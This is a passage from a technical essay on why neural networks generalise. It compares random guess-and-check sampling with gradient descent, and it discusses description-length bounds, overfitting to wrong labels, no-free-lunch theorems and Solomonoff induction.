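Models with a higher estimated λ did need finer rounding. Over much of training, the relation was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

The estimates of λ depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, and the fits leave out the checkpoints where the relation was not linear. Both quantities also rose during training, so they could look closely related even if neither depends on the other. A comparison of separately trained models with the same loss would be more convincing. Urdshals and colleagues also did not test whether a lower λ goes with better predictions. Watanabe's theory implies such a link for Bayesian learning, where the error on new data is about λ/n to leading order.

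### Changing the optimiser

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an experiment that trained the same convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, though some did better than others. Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed the randomness of stochastic gradient descent by using the whole training set at every step. According to Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, this performed comparably to stochastic gradient descent once Geiping and colleagues added explicit regularisation. Random batches therefore seem unnecessary for generalisation, but this experiment still used gradients.

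*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares gradient descent with random sampling, one function at a time. The researchers trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They defined a trained network's function as the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. Only about one in 8 × 10²⁴ of these makes three or fewer mistakes.

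They ran stochastic gradient descent from a million random starts, stopping each run once it fitted the training data. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution you would get by sampling networks at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. They approximated this posterior with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

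Gradient descent and the Gaussian process mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two methods usually gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Agreement was similar with other optimisers, and on clothing pictures and film reviews. On a small set of radar measurements, the optimiser Adam did slightly better than the Gaussian process, with 4.59% error against 5.41%.

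This is good evidence that gradient descent adds little to what an infinitely wide network already favours, at least on easy two-class tasks. But the Gaussian process in the main comparison was not doing guess and check, and the difference matters. It fitted target values of 1 and −1, so it favoured functions whose outputs were close to those targets on the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any output on the right side of zero, however small.

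### Guess and check on a few images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on real networks, drawing each LeNet weight uniformly from −1 to 1. They used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, because larger sets take too long. If the network had no useful bias, each extra image would double the expected number of draws, and 32 images would take about four billion draws.

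They reported that guess and check performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent when they compared networks with similar training losses. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already classifies every training example correctly lowers its loss, so they normalised the weights before measuring the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared test accuracy within each bin. They acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without the bins, because most networks found by guess and check had higher losses.

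The comparison within bins asks whether gradient descent matters once two networks separate the classes equally well. The volume hypothesis concerns what a random search would actually find, so the overall average is the relevant one. Peleg and Hein made that comparison with 2,000 LeNet networks from each method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
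| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. They produce large outputs, so the loss is low as soon as the network gets every training image right. The gradients then become tiny and training almost stops, leaving some images close to the boundary. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, training continues and the boundary moves further from the images. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because rescaling a layer doesn't change how the network classifies.

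Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks they had found by guess and check, which already fitted the data. Almost all of them improved, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the usual way. The best solutions must therefore occupy a small share of the volume, and gradient descent reaches them from almost anywhere. For this task, the volume hypothesis fails if "generalising well" means doing as well as gradient descent.

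Yet 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from a random choice among all functions that fit the training data. The architecture alone is enough for the network to generalise, and gradient descent cuts the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. This matches Mingard and colleagues' distinction between why networks generalise at all and why some generalise better.

The same gap may not exist for large training sets. A network with a true error of 17% has about a one in 20 chance of fitting 16 images by luck, but with 600 images the chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹. So many mediocre networks fit a small set of images that guess and check will often pick one. With 16 images, the theorem about short codewords would guarantee only an error below about 40%, even for a description of five bits.

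### Counting solutions for larger training sets

Guess and check will never be feasible on ordinary training sets. The estimate of P(S) for 10,000 MNIST images in two merged classes, about 10⁻⁶²⁰, implies about 10⁶²⁰ draws. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* instead estimates what guess and check would find, using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.
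2. At each step, it proposes changing a few weights. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower current estimate, and accepts a move to one with a higher estimate only some of the time.
3. After each step, it raises the estimate for the combination where it now is, which discourages it from coming back.
4. When it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it makes the adjustments smaller and continues.

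Among the settings that fit every training image, the most numerous test accuracy is the one that guess and check would almost certainly produce. To make the count manageable, every weight was either 1 or −1. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights and sorted images into ten classes. Some runs still took more than three weeks. These are the test accuracies for the basic network, compared with gradient descent on the whole training set:

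| Training images | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grew from 30 images to 600, gradient descent's accuracy advantage over random sampling shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper concludes that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes the main influence as data become plentiful. But the gap also narrows simply because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results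 therefore don't establish that the two methods would eventually perform equally well. They also don't show how networks with ordinary weights would behave, because the tested networks had weights of 1 and −1, which gradient descent has to be adapted to train.

Other work in the same tradition favours random sampling more strongly. *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) finds that the most numerous solutions generally predict better than those reached by stochastic gradient descent, especially in narrow networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports a similar advantage in very small networks.

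The studies may disagree partly because they define fitting the data differently. Random sampling did well when networks needed a low loss or outputs close to their targets as well as the right classes, as in the 2026 study, the Gaussian process comparison and Chiang and colleagues' bins. It did much worse in experiments that required only the right classes. The stricter requirements reject networks whose boundaries pass very close to the training images.

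This complicates the link between volume and description length. A network whose boundary is far from the training images can tolerate larger changes to its weights, so it should lie in a wider basin and need fewer digits to describe. Guess and check still rarely finds such networks, perhaps because the narrow basins are so numerous that their total volume is larger. Each good solution could then have a shorter description than any mediocre one, even though a random search would usually find a mediocre one.

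### What theory predicts

Several theorems explain how random sampling could generalise in a network much larger than it needs to be. They assume that a smaller network, often called the teacher, could produce the labels. In Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, the teacher has width w and depth d, and the trained ReLU network has width W and depth D. With high probability, the error of a randomly chosen network that fits n examples is at most about

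w·d·W·D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. One can see roughly why by placing the teacher inside the larger network. In each layer, the weights leading into the teacher's w units must be close to particular values, so that the spare units don't disturb them. The weights leading into the spare units can be almost anything. Only about wWD weights need describing, out of roughly W²D. Earlier results of this kind for deep networks required weights with a limited set of values, whereas Madhow and Wang allow any value in a range.

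The saving grows with the width of the network. For a teacher of width 10 and depth 3 inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the formula gives 300,000, while the network has about nine million weights. The formula omits constants and logarithms that could easily cancel this advantage at this size, so the theorem is a better guide to how the error scales than to its actual value.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that the generalisation error can fall to exactly zero. The theorem covers noiseless regression with networks that can reproduce the teacher exactly and have smooth units, which excludes ReLU. Each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. This removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit the examples but don't reproduce the teacher everywhere. The weights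 that do reproduce the teacher satisfy every equation, so their set never shrinks. Once the wrong solutions have fewer dimensions than the right ones, they have no volume by comparison, just as a line has no area.

The number of examples needed is at most

(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of right solutions) + 1

Suppose the teacher has 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and one output, and we train a network with 1,000 hidden units. That network has 12,001 weights, but 1,035 examples are enough. For deep linear networks, the limit on how many examples are needed depends only on the size of the teacher.

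An error of exactly zero is possible because each label is a real number with unlimited digits, so a single label can rule out far more than one bit's worth of functions, which a class label can't do. Yoshida and colleagues also tested LeNet on MNIST and found results consistent with their limit, but they mostly used Adam instead of random sampling, so this gives little evidence about whether gradient descent is necessary. They used guess and check for small linear networks, and the results again agreed with the theory.

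Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check can also fail completely. They study matrix factorisation, in which a network has to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights is known to recover the matrix in some of the same cases, so gradient descent is provably necessary there. As the network gets deeper, however, guess and check becomes almost perfect.

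Both results follow from what random networks compute. A very wide random network produces a matrix whose entries are nearly independent, so the measurements give no information about the parts of the matrix they don't cover. A deep random network multiplies many random matrices together, which gives a product close to rank 1. The theorem about depth assumes that the true matrix also has rank 1, so the deep network is already biased towards the right kind of matrix. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank 1 and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted.

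These results don't agree with the experiments on images, which don't agree with one another either:

| Source | Task | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | two classes, up to 32 images, within bins | better | not compared |
| Peleg and Hein | two classes, up to 32 images | little change | worse |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* | ten classes, 30 to 600 images | slightly better in most cases | mixed |
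| Alexander and colleagues | matrix factorisation | falls to chance | near perfect |

Peleg and Hein attribute the first disagreement to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. When Peleg and Hein normalised it by how sharply the output changes with the input, instead of by the size of the weights, the test accuracy of guess and check within a bin fell with width. They also found that width did not change the probability that a random network fits the data, so describing the labels took the same number of bits in a wide network as in a narrow one. Extra width therefore did not make guess and check overfit, but it improved predictions only under gradient descent.

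The theorem about width probably does not carry over to images. In matrix factorisation, the inputs that correspond to different columns have nothing in common, so a very wide random network treats them independently. Two photographs of the same digit overlap, so even an infinitely wide network tends to give them similar outputs. That is why the Gaussian process could reach an error of 1.61%.

Depth helps guess and check in matrix factorisation because deep networks favour simple matrices and the target is also simple. With images, Peleg and Hein found that deeper networks were less likely to fit the data, which suggests that they match the task less well. They add that depth may well help when there is enough data, but guess and check is too slow for them to test this.

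## What happens when the shortest description must also fit wrong labels?

Most of the results so far assume correct training labels. Real data sets contain mistakes, and overparameterised networks fit those too. This is a hard case for the short-description account because random mistakes follow no pattern. A description that reproduces them has to record which labels are wrong, so it grows with the training set, and the usual guarantee stops improving with more data.

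### The cost of wrong labels in bits

Suppose there are two classes and a short rule gives the correct label for every input, but someone has flipped a random fraction ε of the n training labels. To reproduce the labels as they stand, we can state the rule and then say which εn examples are exceptions. Picking one set of exceptions out of all the possible ones takes about nH(ε) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

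H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits per example, so 1,000 wrong labels among 10,000 add about 4,700 bits.

The earlier bound for classifiers with no training errors, without its final approximation, limits the true error to about 1 − 2^(−K/n) for a codeword of K bits. As n grows, the length of the rule itself becomes negligible per example, K/n approaches H(ε), and the limit becomes

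true error ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(ε))

True error here means the error rate on new examples whose labels are wrong at the same rate, ε, as the training labels, so the best possible value is ε. The limit is 28% when 10% of labels are wrong and 5.4% when 1% are, and more data cannot lower either figure.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by the error they approach as the training set grows to infinity. Overfitting is benign if that error is the best possible, catastrophic if it is no better than random guessing, and tempered if it lies in between. A learner that stays within the limit above is at worst tempered.

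### The shortest program that fits

*Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) proves this limit for a learner that returns the shortest program that fits every training label. The wrong labels can depend on the inputs, and ε is then the error rate of whichever short rule we compare the learner with. The theorem requires that the same input never appears with both labels, and that a program can tell the training inputs apart without reading impractically far into them.

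The main difficulty is showing that a program can fit the exceptions in only nH(ε) extra bits. Storing the rule with a table of exceptions can take too many bits, because the table has to identify each input. If that takes 30 bits per input, 1,000 exceptions take 30,000 bits instead of 4,700. Manoj and Srebro use a numbered list of functions, as in the code based on guess and check. Each function reverses the rule's answer on a random 10% of all possible inputs. It reverses exactly the right training labels with probability 2^(−nH(ε)), so specifying the number of one that does takes about nH(ε) bits.

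These two programs fit the same training data, but the shorter one predicts new labels less accurately. The table hardly ever applies to a new input, so the program that uses it does as well as the rule alone, with an error of 10%. The shorter program's random function also reverses the rule on 10% of new inputs. That program is wrong whenever it reverses a correct label or fails to reverse a flipped one, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 18%.

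Manoj and Srebro prove that if the label flips are independent of the inputs, the error of the shortest program approaches 2ε(1 − ε). The program is barely long enough to record the flips, so it has no bits left to record which inputs were in the training set. It therefore departs from the rule as often on new inputs as on the training inputs.

Their proof also gives a minimum length for any other exact fit. If a fit disagrees with the correct rule on a share q of new inputs, its average length must satisfy

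K/n ≥ −ε log₂ q − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − q)

The right side is smallest at q = ε. These are the results for 10% wrong labels:

| Disagreement with the rule on new inputs | Error on new noisy labels | Minimum bits per example | Limit on error implied by that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.47 | 28% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.68 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.00 | 50% |

Among exact fits that predict better than the shortest one, more accurate predictions require a longer description. The guarantee based on length therefore gets weaker as the actual error falls.

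### Other codes, and leaving mistakes alone

The shortest exact fit is not tempered under every code. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, construct a case in which each input is an endless string of bits and each hypothesis outputs one of those bits as its prediction. One bit matches the label 90% of the time, while each of the others might match it only 40% of the time. With so many bits, one of the bad ones will match every training label by luck. The learner picks it and is wrong on 60% of new examples. A general programming language avoids this problem because it can express "the good bit, flipped wherever random function number 5,012 equals 1". A language that can't describe random functions briefly may not avoid it.

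Zhu and Srebro also study learners that may leave some training labels unfitted. These minimise

λK(h) + log₂(number of ways to place h's training mistakes)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary two-part code, and its worst-case error is exactly 1 − 2^(−H(ε)). Fitting the labels exactly shortens the total description little or not at all, since listing the mistakes separately takes about as many bits as building them into the hypothesis. But it may not lengthen the description much either, and in the worst case the learner chooses the exact fit. If λ grows like √n, then for any code that can express the good rule, the error approaches the best possible. (With flips that are independent of the inputs, this also happens eventually at λ = 1, but no limit on the number of examples needed holds for all codes and sources.) A strong enough preference for short descriptions therefore copes with wrong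 labels by not fitting them, which is impossible if a network is trained until it fits every label.

### Small networks and random networks

Manoj and Srebro's short program would take impractically long to run, because it searches through every possible list of functions. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove similar results for actual networks. The networks take binary inputs, and every weight and unit output is 0 or 1. A small teacher network produces the correct labels, some of which are then flipped.

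Harel and colleagues study one learner that returns the network with the fewest weights that fits the data at a given depth, and another that draws random networks until one fits. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the error of both learners approaches at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), where H is the binary entropy, and exactly 2ε(1 − ε) if the flips are independent of the inputs. Each weight takes one bit, so the number of weights is nearly the network's description length. For n training examples, they construct a fitting network with about nH(ε) weights plus smaller terms. A larger random network can contain this one while most of its extra weights take any value, so the extra weights barely reduce the share of random networks that fit.

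The assumptions are restrictive. The networks need at least 16 layers, and the training set must be much larger than the square of the number of inputs, yet small enough that inputs rarely repeat. For guess and check, the layers must also be wider than about n^(3/4) units, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, that means about 32,000 units per layer and half a million in total. The remaining error term is roughly the number of units times the logarithm of the width, divided by n. In this case it is about 8, so there is no guarantee at that size. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required width may be impractical.

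More precise weights weaken the result further. If each weight can take Q values, the limit on the error for arbitrary noise becomes 1 − Q^(−H(ε)). For four-bit weights and 10% wrong labels, this is 73%, which is worse than guessing. Madhow and Wang allow real-valued weights and let an adversary choose which labels to corrupt, but their limit is about Wε for a network of width W, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a width of 1,000, this is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

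### Where trained networks fall

Mallinar and colleagues trained a convolutional network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with different shares of the training labels flipped, and tested it on correct labels. Once the network fitted every training label, its test error rose with the share of wrong labels. Networks trained on handwritten digits and house numbers behaved similarly. As the training set grew, test error approached roughly the share of wrong training labels, so a network trained with 10% wrong labels misclassified about 10% of the test images.

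The theory predicts this for the shortest program, which reverses the correct rule on a share ε of new inputs. But the match is weak evidence that networks find short descriptions, because a nearest-neighbour classifier also copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, and its description is long. It stores the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar training example.

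Stopping the training early, before the networks had fitted the wrong labels, brought them close to benign. This is consistent with the theory, since a network that hasn't fitted the wrong labels doesn't need the extra bits. But newer experiments suggest that stopping early does not always help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs plus 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper ones reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted the random label of every car, and got little or no worse afterwards. The same happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

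These results show that a network can memorise noise without undoing what it has already learned. They do not establish that overfitting is benign in large networks, because the lowest error during one training run can still be well above the best possible error.

### Hiding the noise

Linear regression shows how a model can fit noise exactly and still predict almost perfectly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study the minimum-norm solution, the one that gradient descent finds from zero. Whether its overfitting is benign depends on the covariance of the inputs, which can be summarised by the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along perpendicular directions. They define two measures of how many directions remain after the k largest:

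r_k = Σ λᵢ / λ_(k+1)  and  R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the sums run over i > k. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² in the labels then adds

σ² (k*/n + n/R_(k*))

to the expected squared error, provided k* is well below n. For this to be small, the data need few directions with large variance and far more than n directions with small, similar variances. The total variance must also be small compared with nλ₁, or the model will not learn the true relationship.

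With 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01, so the noise adds about 2% of its own variance, up to a constant factor. In the small directions, each training input has its own pattern, almost perpendicular to the others. Adding a little of that pattern to the weights shifts the prediction for that input by the full amount of its noise, but shifts the prediction for a typical new input by only about 0.3% as much. The shifts from all 1,000 examples partly cancel, and together come to about a tenth of the typical noise. The fitted function is therefore the sum of a simple part in the ten large directions, which predicts, and a spiky part in the small ones, which memorises the noise. The classifier that Nagarajan and Kolter constructed is much like this.

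*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this split to minimum-norm solutions under other norms. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová find a similar split in kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs. One component of the kernel learns the shared rule, and another provides the capacity to memorise. At one balance between the two, training to an exact fit gives a lower error than stopping early, and lower than any other kernel in the family reaches at any point in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a deep network might learn features with that balance.

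Many low-variance directions are not always available. Mallinar and colleagues calculate that if the variances in kernel regression fall off as i^(−α), with α above 1, the squared error approaches α times the noise variance, so overfitting is tempered. For infinitely wide ReLU networks whose features stay fixed, α is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data, so the error exceeds the noise variance by 100% in one dimension but only 1% in 100 dimensions. Decay faster than any power law, as with the common Gaussian kernel, makes overfitting catastrophic. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) also finds that overfitting shifts gradually from tempered to benign as the input dimension grows, and proves that networks without added constants can overfit catastrophically. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not apply directly even to very wide networks that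 behave like linear models.

### Storing noise without using it

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that every learner that fits its training labels exactly retains the same amount of information about their noise. This amount is n times the entropy of a label given its input. What differs is how much of the noise reaches predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this by imagining that we retrain the learner on many fresh samples and record how unpredictable its answer is for a given new input, in bits. In one task with 4,096 examples and 15% wrong labels on average, every learner stored about 2,437 bits of noise:

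| Learner | Unpredictability of new answers, in bits | Error above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table plus majority vote | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

The lookup table returns the memorised label for a training input. For any other input, it takes a vote among the training examples that share that input's one informative feature. Predictors that take up the same storage can still have different description lengths. Under Manoj and Srebro's inequality, a better fit requires extra bits. These bits are information about the training inputs, which a predictor needs to treat those inputs as exceptions.

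A short-description account therefore predicts tempered overfitting for a network close to the shortest exact fit, and many measured networks overfit this way. The account cannot explain an exact fit that generalises better, because such a fit has a longer description. Averaging over many trees or spreading the noise over many directions can explain why such a fit generalises better.

Description length can still help if we apply it to the simple rule alone. The ordinary bound then applies, and its limit on the error rate falls towards the share of wrong labels as the data grow. As in the comparison by Bazinet and colleagues, the guarantee carries over to the full network if the network and the rule rarely disagree. But we can't work out how often they disagree from the length of the rule, so we need to test them on new inputs or make a separate argument about how the network memorises.

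## Why should simple functions suit real data?

A short rule predicts well only if it fits the labels, and the theorem about short codewords does not guarantee that any short rule will. If every way of labelling the data were equally likely, short rules would almost never fit, and preferring them would not improve predictions. Any explanation based on simplicity therefore also needs the claim that short rules can fit real data.

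### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, make this precise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, each either tasty or not. Suppose we have tried six kinds and disliked them all. There are four possibilities for the other two. The simplest guess, that neither is tasty, is right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one case. The opposite guess, that both are tasty, does equally well. Every learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong when we average over all the possibilities.

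This average gives every possible labelling the same weight, which amounts to choosing each label by a coin toss. We then cannot infer anything about the other labels from those we have seen, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that the theorem assumes a world in which learning is impossible. The random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 created these conditions, and the networks scored about 10% on the test. Wolpert argued that anyone who rejects equal weights must justify some other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert has not given one. They still accept that every learner that relies on data alone fails on some problem that another learner can solve. This weaker result is enough to show that no preference for simplicity suits every problem.

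Goldblum and colleagues prove a version that involves description length. Suppose n examples have random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average training loss, in nats, of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

where K(p) is its description length and c is a small constant. With 50,000 labels in ten classes, a classifier of 10,000 bits cannot get its loss below about 2.16, when guessing gives 2.30. A short classifier still has nearly the same error on old and new examples, but that error is close to 90% on both.

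The same distinction applies to choosing a model by its score on held-out examples. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who use different methods to choose among the same learning algorithms, and concludes that we have no reason in advance to prefer one scientist's choices. Yet Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if we pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, its true error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error, with 99% confidence. Identifying one model among 100 million takes only 27 bits. The held-out scores are therefore reliable whatever the source of the data, but if the labels are random, all the models score about the same, so choosing carefully gains nothing.

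### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning leave out the claim about the data. Their argument has four steps:

1. The classical guarantee for classes with low capacity holds for any source of data, so it does not assume that the world is simple.
2. Deep networks can fit random labels, so their capacity is too high for this explanation.
3. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training selects, which may mean small weights, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity.
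4. No comparable theorem connects these properties to good predictions, so the word "simplicity" makes an assumption about the problem look like a familiar principle.

A class of functions can be simple even when its members are not, and the reverse is also possible. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the class has unlimited capacity because a large enough α can make the curve fit almost any pattern of labels. Conversely, a short list of very long programs, like Shalizi's, has low capacity.

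The countable hypothesis bound seems to refute the fourth step. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under its prior. They point out that Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by appealing to the structure of real data sets.

The reply is right about what anyone can predict in advance, but it understates what the bound establishes afterwards. Once Lotfi and colleagues had compressed their CIFAR-10 network, they could bound its true error without assuming that photographs are simple. Classical theory is similar. Low capacity keeps the gap between training and true error small, but whether the class contains a good classifier depends on the problem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem that limits this gap using description length is as good as the one that uses capacity.

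This argument is stronger against explanations based on small weights or smoothness, because the bounds they give are usually vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. It also succeeds against the inference from "training prefers simple functions" to "networks predict well", which leaves out the premise that some simple function fits the labels.

### Short in which language?

That premise depends on the language in which we measure length. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. If U and V are two general-purpose programming languages, then for every x,

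K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of an interpreter for V written in U. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program gives a U program for the same output. The constant c does not depend on x, so if we fix the two languages and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero.

For a fixed data set, however, the constant can be decisive. If a classifier needs 10,000 bits in V and is trained on 50,000 examples, an interpreter of 1,000 bits would raise the penalty in the bound only from 0.26 to 0.28, but one of 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) would raise it to 0.87. With the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the longer interpreter would raise the penalty from 0.05 to 0.17.

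We can give any function a short description if we choose the language after choosing the function. For example, we can let the program 0 stand for that function and put a 1 in front of every program in the old language. The function then takes one bit to describe, and everything else takes only one bit more than before. *Solomonoff induction*, by Tom Sterkenburg, therefore concludes that the complexities of a given sequence in two languages can differ by "literally anything".

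But this trick cannot favour many functions at once. Every language has few short codewords, so if we want to favour a million functions, each needs about 20 bits. We must also choose the language before seeing the labels, as with any code in the theorem. The bound therefore holds even though description length depends on the language. But we have to explain why functions that fit photographs are short in a language chosen without looking at the labels, such as an ordinary programming language or the code implied by a network's random weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues accordingly count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

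### Can Solomonoff induction supply the justification?

Solomonoff's method of prediction might seem to justify a preference for short programs without any assumption about the data. It combines all the candidate predictors, giving predictor i a starting weight w(i), and it has a strong guarantee. If μᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to a sequence x, the combination gives x the probability

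ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x)

This sum is at least as large as any of its terms. Taking logarithms shows that the combination needs at most −log₂ w(i) more bits than predictor i to encode the sequence, however long the sequence is. For a predictor with a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most 20 bits.

Sterkenburg points out that this proof requires only that every predictor in the pool has some weight. It works just as well if we give the largest weights to complicated predictors, so it doesn't depend on simplicity. He also cites a theorem that the same family of universal priors arises from random programs whose bits are not equally likely to be 0 or 1. Shorter programs need not be more probable under such a distribution, so even the link between weight and length depends on how we choose to describe the prior.

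*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defends the method's dependence on a choice of language. Changing the universal machine changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant, and the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible machine. This is true, but success may require far more data than any actual data set contains.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so a practical learner could at most approximate it, for example by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps. Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate it rules out no computable learner, because any such learner counts as an approximation if we pick a suitable universal machine. Each approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always come to agree. Defenders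 must then either accept a method that nobody can use or give up the claim that it works universally.

Mingard and colleagues think Solomonoff's prior resembles the distribution of functions that random networks compute, since both allow every hypothesis but strongly favour simple ones. Sterkenburg finds it interesting that the network's prior matches real data, but thinks the match needs explaining. We would still need to know which kinds of data this bias suits. We cannot learn this from Solomonoff's theory, because its guarantee applies to every computable source.

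A related argument is that natural processes resemble computers running random programs, and so tend to produce simple patterns. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) finds that the argument holds less well for maps that are not universal computers, because many of their simple outputs are improbable. For one such map, a finite-state transducer, predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time when outputs were sampled uniformly. The paper concludes that the case for preferring simple hypotheses about the physical world is valid but somewhat weaker.

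### Evidence that real labels are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues measured the simplicity of data more directly, by compressing a dataset's labels into two parts: a trained network and the labels encoded using its predictions. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of a varied group of tabular datasets, the two parts together were much shorter than a plain list of the labels.

This rules out the world of the no-free-lunch theorems, in which labels are random, but even slight compression would do that. Random labels have only about a one in 10³⁰ chance of being compressible by 100 bits under a code fixed in advance. Saving 100 bits on 50,000 labels would therefore be overwhelming evidence against randomness, but it would not be enough for a useful generalisation bound. The sample of problems is also unlikely to be typical, since people rarely publish a benchmark on which no method beats guessing.

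Goldblum and colleagues tested whether different kinds of data share the same simplicity. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true of these. The networks still predicted well, and their compressed descriptions gave error bounds fairly close to their test errors. A preference that helps with photographs can therefore also help with very different data.

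Goldblum and colleagues also looked for the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in the larger versions. GPT-3 had learned from human text, so this result may reflect patterns in the text as much as the network's own bias. A GPT-2 with random weights avoids that problem because it has not been trained on any text. It was exponentially more likely to produce strings that repeat a short block, such as 0101010101, than strings with no short repeating block. However, "simple" here means only "repetitive", which is much narrower than having a short program.

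### Does physics make data simple?

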